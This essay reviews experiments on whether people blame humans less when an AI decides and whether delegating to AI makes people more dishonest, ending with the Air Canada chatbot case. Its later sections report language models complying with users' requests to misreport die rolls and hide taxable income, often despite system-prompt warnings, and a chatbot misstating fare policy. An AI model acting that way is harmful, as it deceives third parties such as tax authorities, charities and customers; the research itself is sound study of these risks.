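The Dutch ministers who resigned weren't necessarily the people most to blame, and the public could also misjudge who is most to blame at Birch. Suppose a local newspaper reports that software picked Maria, that Ivo released her letter and that the director bought the software. Readers might blame the director less than they would blame Tom at Alder. Researchers can test this by giving different groups matching stories, or real money to punish each other with, and comparing their responses.

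Readers can blame the software without blaming the director any less. Moral laundering works on the public only if people blame those behind the machine less than they would have if no machine had been used. Many experiments measure only how much people blame the machine, so they don't test this.

### Early evidence that machines give cover

In 2022 the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published a set of experiments on sexist hiring, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. Participants were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues attributed this to people's doubt that an algorithm could be motivated by prejudice. According to *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, many other psychologists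 have found that people tolerate immoral decisions from an AI more readily than equally immoral ones from a human.

That reaction is partly reasonable, because a recruiter who rejects women out of contempt shows malice that a careless buyer of software doesn't. But people who consider only the software's lack of malice may never ask whether the company was careless in using it.

The people affected by a decision may also be more forgiving. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision from an AI than to one from a human, because they thought the AI's decision was fairer. If Maria assumed there was a good reason for the software's decision, the director would avoid blame from the person with the most cause to complain.

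*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real payments instead of stories. At a German university, 149 participants each tried ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One of the ten answers, drawn at random, decided whether a third participant got extra pay. Without knowing what had happened, that third participant said how much, up to €4, to add to or take from the chooser's pay in each possible case.

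The table gives the average amount they added to the chooser's pay when the answer was wrong.

| | Chooser's own mistake | Delegate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human delegate available | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Algorithm available | €0.85 | €1.30 |

On average, people gave money even after a bad result, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. After a bad result, choosers who had relied on the algorithm received significantly larger rewards than choosers who had made the mistake themselves, but choosers who had relied on another person did not. After a good result, rewards did not differ significantly by who had done the puzzles. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

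They tested each row of the table separately, so their figures support this less firmly than it sounds. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even though the two don't differ significantly from each other. People gained about 35 cents more by delegating to the algorithm than to a human, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard error of that difference at about 27 cents, so chance could easily have produced it.

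People may find it easier to blame an AI that seems human. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that tagged a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind they saw in the AI, its share rose by about four percentage points and the company's fell by about three.

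In a second study, Joo described an AI to some participants as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay, who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. They blamed Tay more than other participants blamed a nameless program. But this time participants rated each party separately instead of dividing 100% of the blame, and those told about Tay didn't blame the company significantly less. In a third study, Joo invented an AI called Tony who played the guitar, and participants again divided 100% of the blame. The company's share fell again, but the drop was barely significant, even on a lenient test that counts only changes in the expected direction. In all three studies, participants blamed the company more than the AI.

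When the shares of blame have to add up to 100%, people can't blame Tony and still blame the company as much as before, although most people wouldn't blame one of the two thieves who stole the safe any less because the other was also to blame. Joo's first and third studies therefore show that people divided blame differently. In the second study, people were free to blame everyone more, and there was no sign that they blamed the company less.

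### When the machine gave no extra cover

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied people who follow bad advice. Sixty participants were offered points worth real money and chose between keeping 100 and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon offset scheme. Some had first read a text recommending one of the options, written either by another person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans judged selfish and generous choices made after each kind of advice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the person they were judging.

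| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| A person recommended the selfish option | 4.35 |
| An AI recommended the selfish option | 4.33 |
| A person recommended the generous option | 6.21 |
| An AI recommended the generous option | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment of selfish people by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a person. The study was large enough to suggest that any difference between the effects of AI and human advice is no more than about a third of a point. If Ivo had merely followed the software's recommendation, he might expect about as much sympathy as if he had followed a colleague's.

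Leib and colleagues also asked the judges to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For people who took selfish advice, the average was 38 with a human adviser and 36 with an AI. The judges held people slightly more responsible for following an AI, which is the opposite of laundering, but the difference is tiny and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory. They suggest several reasons why it didn't affect the punishment. The judges may not have cared enough about the difference to pay to act on it. The scale also made them think about the adviser, whereas they could punish only the decision-maker.

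In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently and contributed to some harm. Participants put more blame on the one that had broken a rule than on the one that had followed the rules, and it made no difference whether the rule-breaker was the human or the machine. In the last of the three studies, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The machine in these stories worked beside a person, so the studies don't show how participants would have judged whoever put it there.

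People may even blame a person more when that person works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nobody can tell which member caused it. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people gave the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a human. They did this even when they imagined being the employee, giving themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a person in the first study.

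Nyilasy and colleagues link this to autonomy. Participants thought that the AI had less freedom to act than a person would, so they expected the human to have been in charge. How much of a mind they saw in the AI didn't explain the effect. These results suggest that Ivo should worry more than the director, because the person working with the AI got the extra blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. They don't show what participants thought of the managers who had put an AI on the loans team. The finding conflicts with earlier work by the psychologist Daniel Shank and colleagues, which, according to Feier and colleagues, found that people put less blame on a human who monitors an AI than on one in an all-human team.

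A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined the results of studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human partner that performed equally well. Across the twelve studies that measured responsibility, people assigned less of it to machines on average. The effect was g = −0.51, meaning the machine's average rating was about half a standard deviation below the human's. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to −0.30, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

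The effect was stronger in the nine studies where people imagined the encounter (−0.63) than in the three where they interacted with a partner in a laboratory (−0.19, not significantly different from zero). Three studies are too few to rely on, but they give a reason to expect weaker effects in real cases than in the imagined ones used in most experiments on blame and AI.

The meta-analysis covers how much responsibility people assign to the machine, including credit for good results. When they assign it little, the results don't show whether they hold the manufacturer, themselves or nobody responsible for the rest. Zhou and colleagues also found no studies of generative AI that met their criteria, so the machines in their sample were mostly simpler than those people use now. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and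 concluded that people treat machines as having "partial" moral agency, which varies with how human a machine seems and where people use it.

### What the person asked the AI to do

The director of Birch gave the system a rule about absences. Another director might tell an AI agent to cut costs and let it work out how. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how much this difference matters to people. In its story, Henry Brown wants money for a political campaign, and a widely used AI system hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions and rated Brown and the AI separately, on scales from 0 to 100.

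In one version, Brown told the AI to raise money by breaking into the accounts, so he set both the goal and the means. Participants gave him 87 points of blame and the AI 47. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to rob the bank. Brown's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In the last, Brown only talked about his political plans, and the AI chose to seek money and power without being asked. Blame barely changed from the second version, with 49 points for Brown and 73 for the AI.

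Brown and the AI were rated on separate scales, so blaming the AI more didn't require blaming Brown less. But the drop in his rating from 87 to 50 doesn't prove that using an AI protected him. Brown did something much worse in the first version, where he ordered a crime. Someone who asked a human assistant to make money quickly would also get less blame than someone who told the assistant to steal it. If anything, 50 points is a lot for a man who made a vague request to a popular product. Participants may have thought he should have supervised it.

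To find out what difference the AI itself made, Carro and Lagnado tested a new group of 160 people with the roles swapped, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares the average blame that a human and an AI received in the same role.

| Part in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
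| Decides alone to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every part. The gap was widest for carrying out an order, probably because people think a human could have refused. An AI that decided alone to rob the bank got less blame than a human who robbed it on orders.

None of these versions has one human instructing another, so they don't show whether participants blamed Brown less for using an AI than they would have for hiring a person. Carro and Lagnado point to an earlier study by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado with two humans, in which participants generally picked the one who carried out the act as its main cause. When an AI carried out Brown's explicit order, participants picked Brown. The two studies used different stories, but the results suggest that people may hold someone more responsible for explicitly ordering a machine to do wrong than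 for giving the same order to a person.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants judged the developer severely and rated the AI about the same as before. They blamed Brown less for his vague request, even though the new story added that he had left the AI unsupervised.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. This lowered Brown's blame from 50 points to 28 when his request was vague, even though the request itself hadn't changed. When he had ordered the robbery, splitting the AI did not significantly reduce his blame. A firm that presents its software as a chain of planners, checkers and tools might therefore attract less blame than one that says it bought a program, at least if nobody knows what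 the firm told the program to do.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

American law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can be at fault, which is a practical problem for a jury that blames one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what jurors might do with the blame they would have given the AI. They gave 199 American mock jurors two stories each from a set of four about accidental harm. In the stories, a fraudster's victim fell for a cloned voice, a man with kidney trouble followed an AI's diet plan, an author's manuscript leaked, or an AI deleted a business's data.

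The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user who had prompted the AI, the AI's deployer (in these stories, the company that offered the AI) and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two stories they judged. They gave it some fault in 97 of the 389 individual judgements (25%). Jurors blamed the AI much more often over the manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%) than over the cloned voice (16%) and the diet (9.5%). In the manuscript and deleted-data stories, the deployer had a part in causing the harm.

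Some jurors treated the AI almost as an independent wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the blame for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI. This suggests that a general tendency to humanise software isn't the main reason people blame it. The result is compatible with Joo's, because Joo asked people about the particular AI in the story.

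Three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, each handled its 15% differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
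| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

Blame leakage happens when an AI's blame moves to its user or victim instead of its deployer. Nguyen and colleagues measure it in two ways. For absolute leakage, they assume that the deployer should take all of the AI's share, as juror A decided, so any rise in the combined shares of the victim and the user counts as leakage. Juror B added 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user, for a leakage of 8. Juror C added 15 and 10, for a leakage of 25. This is more than the AI's whole share because C also took 10 points off the deployer.

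The baseline for proportional leakage is that everybody's share grows at the same rate. Without the AI's 15%, the other shares add up to 85, so each is multiplied by 100/85 to bring the total back to 100. The victim's 10% becomes 11.8%, the deployer's 40% becomes 47.1%, and the user's 35% becomes 41.2%. Juror B's answer matches these figures after rounding, so B has no proportional leakage. Juror C gave the victim 13.2 points more than the baseline and the user 3.8 more, for a proportional leakage of 17 points.

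In general, if the AI's first share is *a*, and *V* and *U* are the shares of the victim and the user in the first and second rounds, the two measures are:

- Absolute leakage = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁)
- Proportional leakage = (*V*₂ + *U*₂) − (*V*₁ + *U*₁) × 100 / (100 − *a*)

Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes and counted how often the victim or the user took on some of the AI's blame. By the absolute measure, this happened in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. By the proportional measure, it happened in 26 of 95, or 27%. The proportional measure excludes two judgements that had put all the fault on the AI, because they left no other shares to scale up. The victim took on extra blame in 40 of the 71 cases and in 13 of the 26.

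The gap between 73% and 27% arises because the two measures use different baselines. Juror B counts towards the 73% but hasn't changed their mind about anybody, since they still divide blame among the victim, deployer and user in the same proportions as before. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee will still object to B's verdict, but the 27% is much better evidence that people turn against victims and users when they can't blame a machine. Even the 27% may be a little high, because some jurors would have changed their answers anyway, and no control group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

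Suppose the victim, the manuscript's author, has lost $100,000, and the court reduces the damages by the author's own share of the fault. The author would recover $90,000 under Juror A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

Jurors could also adjust their verdicts in light of the financial consequences. In a final round, most learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% at fault. They moved someone's share of fault across the cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned such a rule. One juror who did so reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49%, explaining, "I am keeping my Phase 2 attribution with a small adjustment."

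### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in whether the AI advised or decided. GPT-4 only gave advice, and a person then made a simple choice between keeping money and sharing it, so the advice couldn't hide it if the person was selfish. In the vague version of the bank story, the AI made the important choice and Brown never mentioned a crime. A person who acts on an AI's advice keeps most of the blame, but much of it can shift to the AI when the AI makes the decision.

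How vague the instruction was matters at least as much. Brown got 37 points less blame when he didn't name the crime, a far larger difference than any that Leib and colleagues found. Birch's director should therefore get a great deal of blame, because the director agreed that absences would count whatever their cause. But newspaper readers may not know about that meeting. If they know only that the firm bought software to judge reliability, they will see the director as similar to Brown in the version where he only asked for money. Whether anybody publishes the minutes may therefore affect how much the public blames the director more than the use of AI does.

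The outcome matters too. Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment favoured people who had delegated to the algorithm, but only when it got the answer wrong. People may feel that nobody can prevent a machine from making an honest mistake, such as a wrong answer to a puzzle. That reasoning doesn't apply to keeping money from a charity, because doing so isn't a mistake.

The way researchers ask the question can itself shift blame. People who divide 100% of the blame must take some from someone else to give any to the AI. People who rate each party on a separate scale don't have to, and people who must pay to punish may decide that a small difference isn't worth the money. It also matters whether people are judging themselves or others. Joo cites a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian in which people gave an AI responsibility for their own misdeeds but not for other people's. Participants who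 imagined being the loan officer in Nyilasy and colleagues' study took more responsibility, but they hadn't really done anything wrong and had nothing to lose by accepting it.

Finally, the experiments make different comparisons. A director considering replacing managers with software would want to know whether the public blames a director less for the software's mistakes than for the managers'. The hiring experiments and the puzzle experiment come closest to testing this, and both give some support to laundering, though the puzzle evidence is weak. Most of the others compare how much people blame a machine and a human, or compare one human helper with another. Even for cars, the results conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more across all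 the situations it tested.

### Whether the people who blame are right

Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because their 160 participants still held users and developers responsible for what a very independent AI had done. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that blaming these people would be unjust. The results are compatible with that argument, since blame can be unjust even when many people assign it.

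Some details that changed people's answers are plainly irrelevant to who deserves blame. The company in Joo's third study had behaved no better when its AI was called Tony and played the guitar. Brown made the same request whether his AI had one component or two. A theory of responsibility that copied people's answers would imply that a company becomes less blameworthy when it gives its software a name.

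Other patterns are more sensible. Participants blamed Brown much more when he had asked for the robbery than when he had asked for money, and those who read Meier and colleagues' stories cared about who had broken a rule. Philosophers also consider intention and rule-breaking, and one who thought Brown equally to blame in both versions would need to explain why. Still, the reason to agree with the participants is that ordering a robbery is worse than asking for money, which would be true even if most of them hadn't thought so.

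People's mistakes about blame can do damage. Feier and colleagues mention that after Elaine Herzberg's death, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. Juror C's change of mind would have cost the author another $15,000, although C had learned only that the law doesn't count an AI as a person, and nothing new about what the author did.

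## Do people behave worse when they can hand a decision to an AI?

The chance to use software might also change what people are willing to decide. Suppose the director of Birch would be ashamed to dismiss a sick woman in person. Researchers call that discomfort a moral cost. People feel it when they see themselves as dishonest or unfair, or think that others see them that way. If using a machine reduces this discomfort, more people may make bad decisions, whether or not anyone blames them less afterwards.

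### Excuses that need no machine

People can find ways to feel less guilty about selfish choices without any AI. Many experiments on this question use the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides some money with a recipient, who has to accept the split. Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), found that dictators became less generous when they could leave the effect of their choice uncertain.

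In one version, two dictators chose at the same time, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that 65% of these dictators made the selfish choice, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. Sharing the decision gave them an excuse, even though either one could have guaranteed a fair split. In another version, dictators could click a button to find out how their choice would affect the recipient. Many preferred not to know, and fair choices became rarer. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed this in a stricter, double-blind experiment. Ivo did something similar when he left Maria's file closed.

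People can also avoid an unpleasant choice by paying someone else to make it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people either shared out money themselves over several rounds or hired agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested how much of this comes from fear of punishment. Groups of four had 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give the second player 9 and leave the other two 1 each. The first player could also pass the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair split. When the other two couldn't punish anyone, 17% of first players passed the choice on. When one of them could, 56% did, and this left them better off because the punishment mostly fell on whoever had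 made the final choice. The 17% had no punishment to avoid, so perhaps they wanted to tell themselves that somebody else had been greedy.

The option to delegate changed who made the unfair choice much more than how often someone made it. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split if the first player had to decide, and 39% if that player could delegate.

### Rules, examples and goals

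A machine might offer a better excuse than a human agent if people can get it to cheat without describing the cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with the die-roll task, in which people see ten rolls of a die on a screen, report each number, and earn one cent for every spot they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating on this task predicts real-world dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

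The first study had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to let a machine report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- Participants who set rules told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Those who supplied examples chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports were always correct, sometimes too high, or always six.
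- Those who set a goal turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants. Those offered a machine could choose to report for themselves instead, and about half used the machine. The two studies had very similar results, though the second study's figures for machines cover only the people who used one.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
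|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Reporting every roll correctly | About 95% |
| Through a machine with explicit rules | Telling it to report every number correctly | About 75% |
| Through a machine trained on examples | Choosing the examples with correct reports | About 50% |
| Through a machine with a goal | Turning the dial all the way to accuracy | About 15% |

The director of Birch could write a rule that counts hospital absences against a worker, train the system on the past decisions of the firm's harshest manager, or tell it to cut the cost of absence. All three might lead to Maria's dismissal, but only the rule makes the director put the unfair part into words. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions produced more cheating because they give people plausible deniability, the ability to claim, to others or to themselves, that they never asked for anything wrong.

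Handing a decision to a machine isn't much of an excuse if people know what the machine will do. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would report, and the most common answers were right, so someone who picked the examples full of sixes had little reason to be surprised by the result.

The 15% figure probably makes people look worse than they were. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had about a 14% chance of being classed as honest. Someone who moved it one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, although that is a much less obvious request to cheat than choosing examples in which every report is six. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. According to the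 Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants in this condition cheated as much as they could, far more than would have done so by setting the dial at random.

The dial may also have given people permission. If a researcher provides a setting called "maximize profit", a participant could reasonably think it is there to be used. The result is still relevant, because a company that sells personnel software might well include a setting called "maximize savings", and its customers could draw the same conclusion.

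Two of the results don't fit the idea of deniability very well. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this, because a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one leaves no room for deniability. Perhaps it is easier to set a dishonest rule once, in advance, than to look at a one and type a six each time. The researchers had also predicted that more people would use the machine when they could instruct it vaguely. People did take advantage of a vague method when they had one, but about half used the machine whichever method they had, so there was no sign that vagueness attracted them to it.

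### Is it the machine or the vagueness?

Those two studies compare using a machine with doing the task oneself, so they don't show whether a machine is more tempting than a human agent. The director could also tell a human manager to cut the cost of absence and then avoid asking how.

In the third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write two instructions in ordinary language, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot, which allowed a direct comparison. Based on what the writers said they wanted the agent to report, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for chatbots. Independent readers, who didn't know which agent each instruction was for, thought 40% asked for cheating and also saw no difference between the two groups.

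A fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. In the part about giving instructions, the researchers analysed the answers of 695 people, who earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. For every $100 earned, people would have hidden about $2.10 more by using the machine, and the Red Cross would have received about 74 cents less. Köbis and colleagues point out that a two-point gap could still matter a great deal to a tax authority.

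Each participant in these two studies wrote instructions for both agents, and those who wanted to seem consistent might have asked the same of both. The difference could therefore be bigger if each person instructed only one agent. On the present evidence, though, how people give instructions matters much more than whether the agent is a machine. About as many people asked for cheating in ordinary language as in explicit rules, and far more did so with a dial. People can hint at cheating with either a dial or ordinary language, but in ordinary language they have to think of the hint and write it down.

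No participant in these studies set a dial for a human agent, so giving a vague order to a person might be just as tempting as giving one to an AI. If so, the main danger of AI would be that it makes vague orders more common.

People can also get what they want without giving instructions, by choosing the right agent. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing what it had reported in the past. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is closer to how Birch would buy software. A director who compares products by how many people each one got rid of at other firms doesn't need to ask for anything improper.

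*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites this research as showing that delegation will make dishonest behaviour more likely. That is a fair summary of how people who delegated the task compared with people who did it themselves, but it would be misleading if applied to the comparison between human and machine agents, because people made nearly the same requests of both.

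### Keeping more of the money with ChatGPT's help

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) looked for an effect of the AI itself. Participants received $10 to split with a recipient as they chose, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were more likely to use it.

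People chose for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, so lower giving among its users doesn't show that it made anyone give less. Among 100 dictators, 35 might already have decided to give $2 and the other 65 to give $4. If only the 35 meaner dictators involve ChatGPT, its users will give half as much as everyone else, but the average gift will be $3.30, the same as it would have been without ChatGPT.

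Tontrup and Sprigman partly answer this. They found that prosocial people, who would be expected to give more, were more likely than selfish people to involve the AI. If ChatGPT had attracted selfish people, the pattern should have been the opposite. The result fits their explanation that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from an excuse. But a generous person can still decide to be selfish on a particular day and then look for an excuse. Believing that the AI was responsible could be part of that excuse rather than the reason for involving it.

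The experiment also had a control condition in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps, because putting anything between the dictator and the recipient might make it easier to be mean. If people behave differently with ChatGPT than with the program, the likely reason is that they see ChatGPT as something that can take responsibility. The fairest test would compare the average gift of everyone offered ChatGPT with that of everyone offered the program, including those who declined. If offers are assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who had already decided to be mean.

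Kirchkamp and Strobel expected a computer to be a worse excuse for selfishness than a person, because it can't really share responsibility. In their 2016 experiment at a German university, participants called dictators chose between €10 for everyone and a selfish split that gave them €12 and the recipient €2. Some decided alone. Others decided with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. The dictators knew that the computer chose it as often as people had in earlier rounds.

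The experiment had 399 participants, including recipients, and found no significant difference in how often dictators chose selfishly, whether they decided alone, with another person or with a computer. Those who shared the decision with another person felt less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone, by 14 points out of 100, and those who shared it with a computer felt about as responsible as those who shared it with a person. All three groups of dictators reported about the same amount of guilt. Feeling less responsible evidently doesn't always make people behave much worse.

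This is only weak evidence that machines make no difference. Each group had only about 61 dictators who made a choice, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. It also found no significant effect of sharing the decision with a human, although the earlier experiment had found a gap of 39 points. As Kirchkamp and Strobel had predicted, selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone, more common among those who shared the decision with the computer and most common among those who shared it with another person, but chance could explain that order. The dictators also had little room to blame the computer, because everyone knew how it chose and they still had to select the selfish option themselves.

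People may find it easier to act selfishly when many other people's choices train the same AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants made choices that trained an algorithm, which then made moral choices of its own. When each person's data had less influence on the algorithm, more of the choices were selfish. A member of a large committee can also use the excuse that one person's contribution hardly matters, but when a system learns from thousands of people, all of them can use it.

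### Agents that don't refuse

Whoever receives a dishonest request can refuse it. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions in the die-roll study and 869 in the tax study, and offered them a bonus for doing what whoever wrote the instructions wanted. They also gave the instructions to language models. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports how often the people and the models complied with requests to cheat as much as possible.

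| Task | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

Machines still complied more than humans when the researchers swapped the instructions written for each. So the difference wasn't just due to people writing more bluntly to machines.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel bad when they cheat for somebody else and that machines don't. The tax results make people look less honest than this implies. When told to declare nothing, human agents and machines each declared the full income 35% of the time. But people declared part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with only 4% for machines. Some of these people may have been uncomfortable with cheating completely, and others may have misunderstood the instruction.

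Cheating can therefore increase even if people's requests stay the same. If 100 people ask an agent to lie about every die roll, then at these rates human agents would do it for 42 of them and machines for 93. The people who used machines are no more dishonest than the others, and the 58 whose human agents didn't fully comply can't take credit for their agents' restraint. If Birch replaces Ivo with a program that releases the letters automatically, it loses someone who might have refused, although that matters only if Ivo would have opened the files.

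The models in these tests are now old. The die-roll study's main comparison used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. All four usually complied with requests to cheat fully, but current models may not. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that language models were more likely to be honest if they reasoned before answering, and that more reasoning increased their honesty further. This gives some hope for today's reasoning models, but the finding concerns a model's own honesty, and a model that rarely lies on its own account might still lie when a user tells it to. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark released in October, tests AI agents for deception in coding and in invented professional situations. Volunteers checked records of what the agents did but didn't attempt the tasks themselves, so the benchmark can't show whether people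 would have behaved better.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating with warnings. One reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a third forbade it outright. They put each warning either in the system prompt, where a company sets a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually became honest after any of the warnings. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the researchers put the ban at the end of the user's message. Similarly, when AISI replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software project, the model usually obeyed a ban, but the moral reason for the ban had no effect.

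A ban at the end of the user's message isn't much of a safeguard, because a user who wants the AI to cheat won't add one. A company could put the ban in the system prompt, where it worked less well, but it would first have to think of every kind of cheating its customers might ask for.

It may be easier to change what people can ask for, or whether they delegate at all. In both the die-roll study with written instructions and the tax study, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which people had to delegate a decision that affected someone else. Only about 27% chose a computer over a human, although the computer was designed to decide just as people had. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that people should always have the option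 not to delegate, perhaps as the default.

They also recommend avoiding systems that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. Before running, Birch's software could require the director to state in writing whether time in hospital counts against a worker. Some directors would still say yes, just as about a quarter of the participants who had to write explicit rules told the machine to cheat. But Maria could then ask who had signed the statement.

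## Can an organisation plead in law that the AI decided?

If Maria sued Birch, its director might want to tell the court that the software had picked her. Air Canada tried something similar. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

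Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was, in effect, suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports often attribute those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's reading of its argument. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also have excused it from liability for its human staff's mistakes, so the argument was bad even without the chatbot.

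Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

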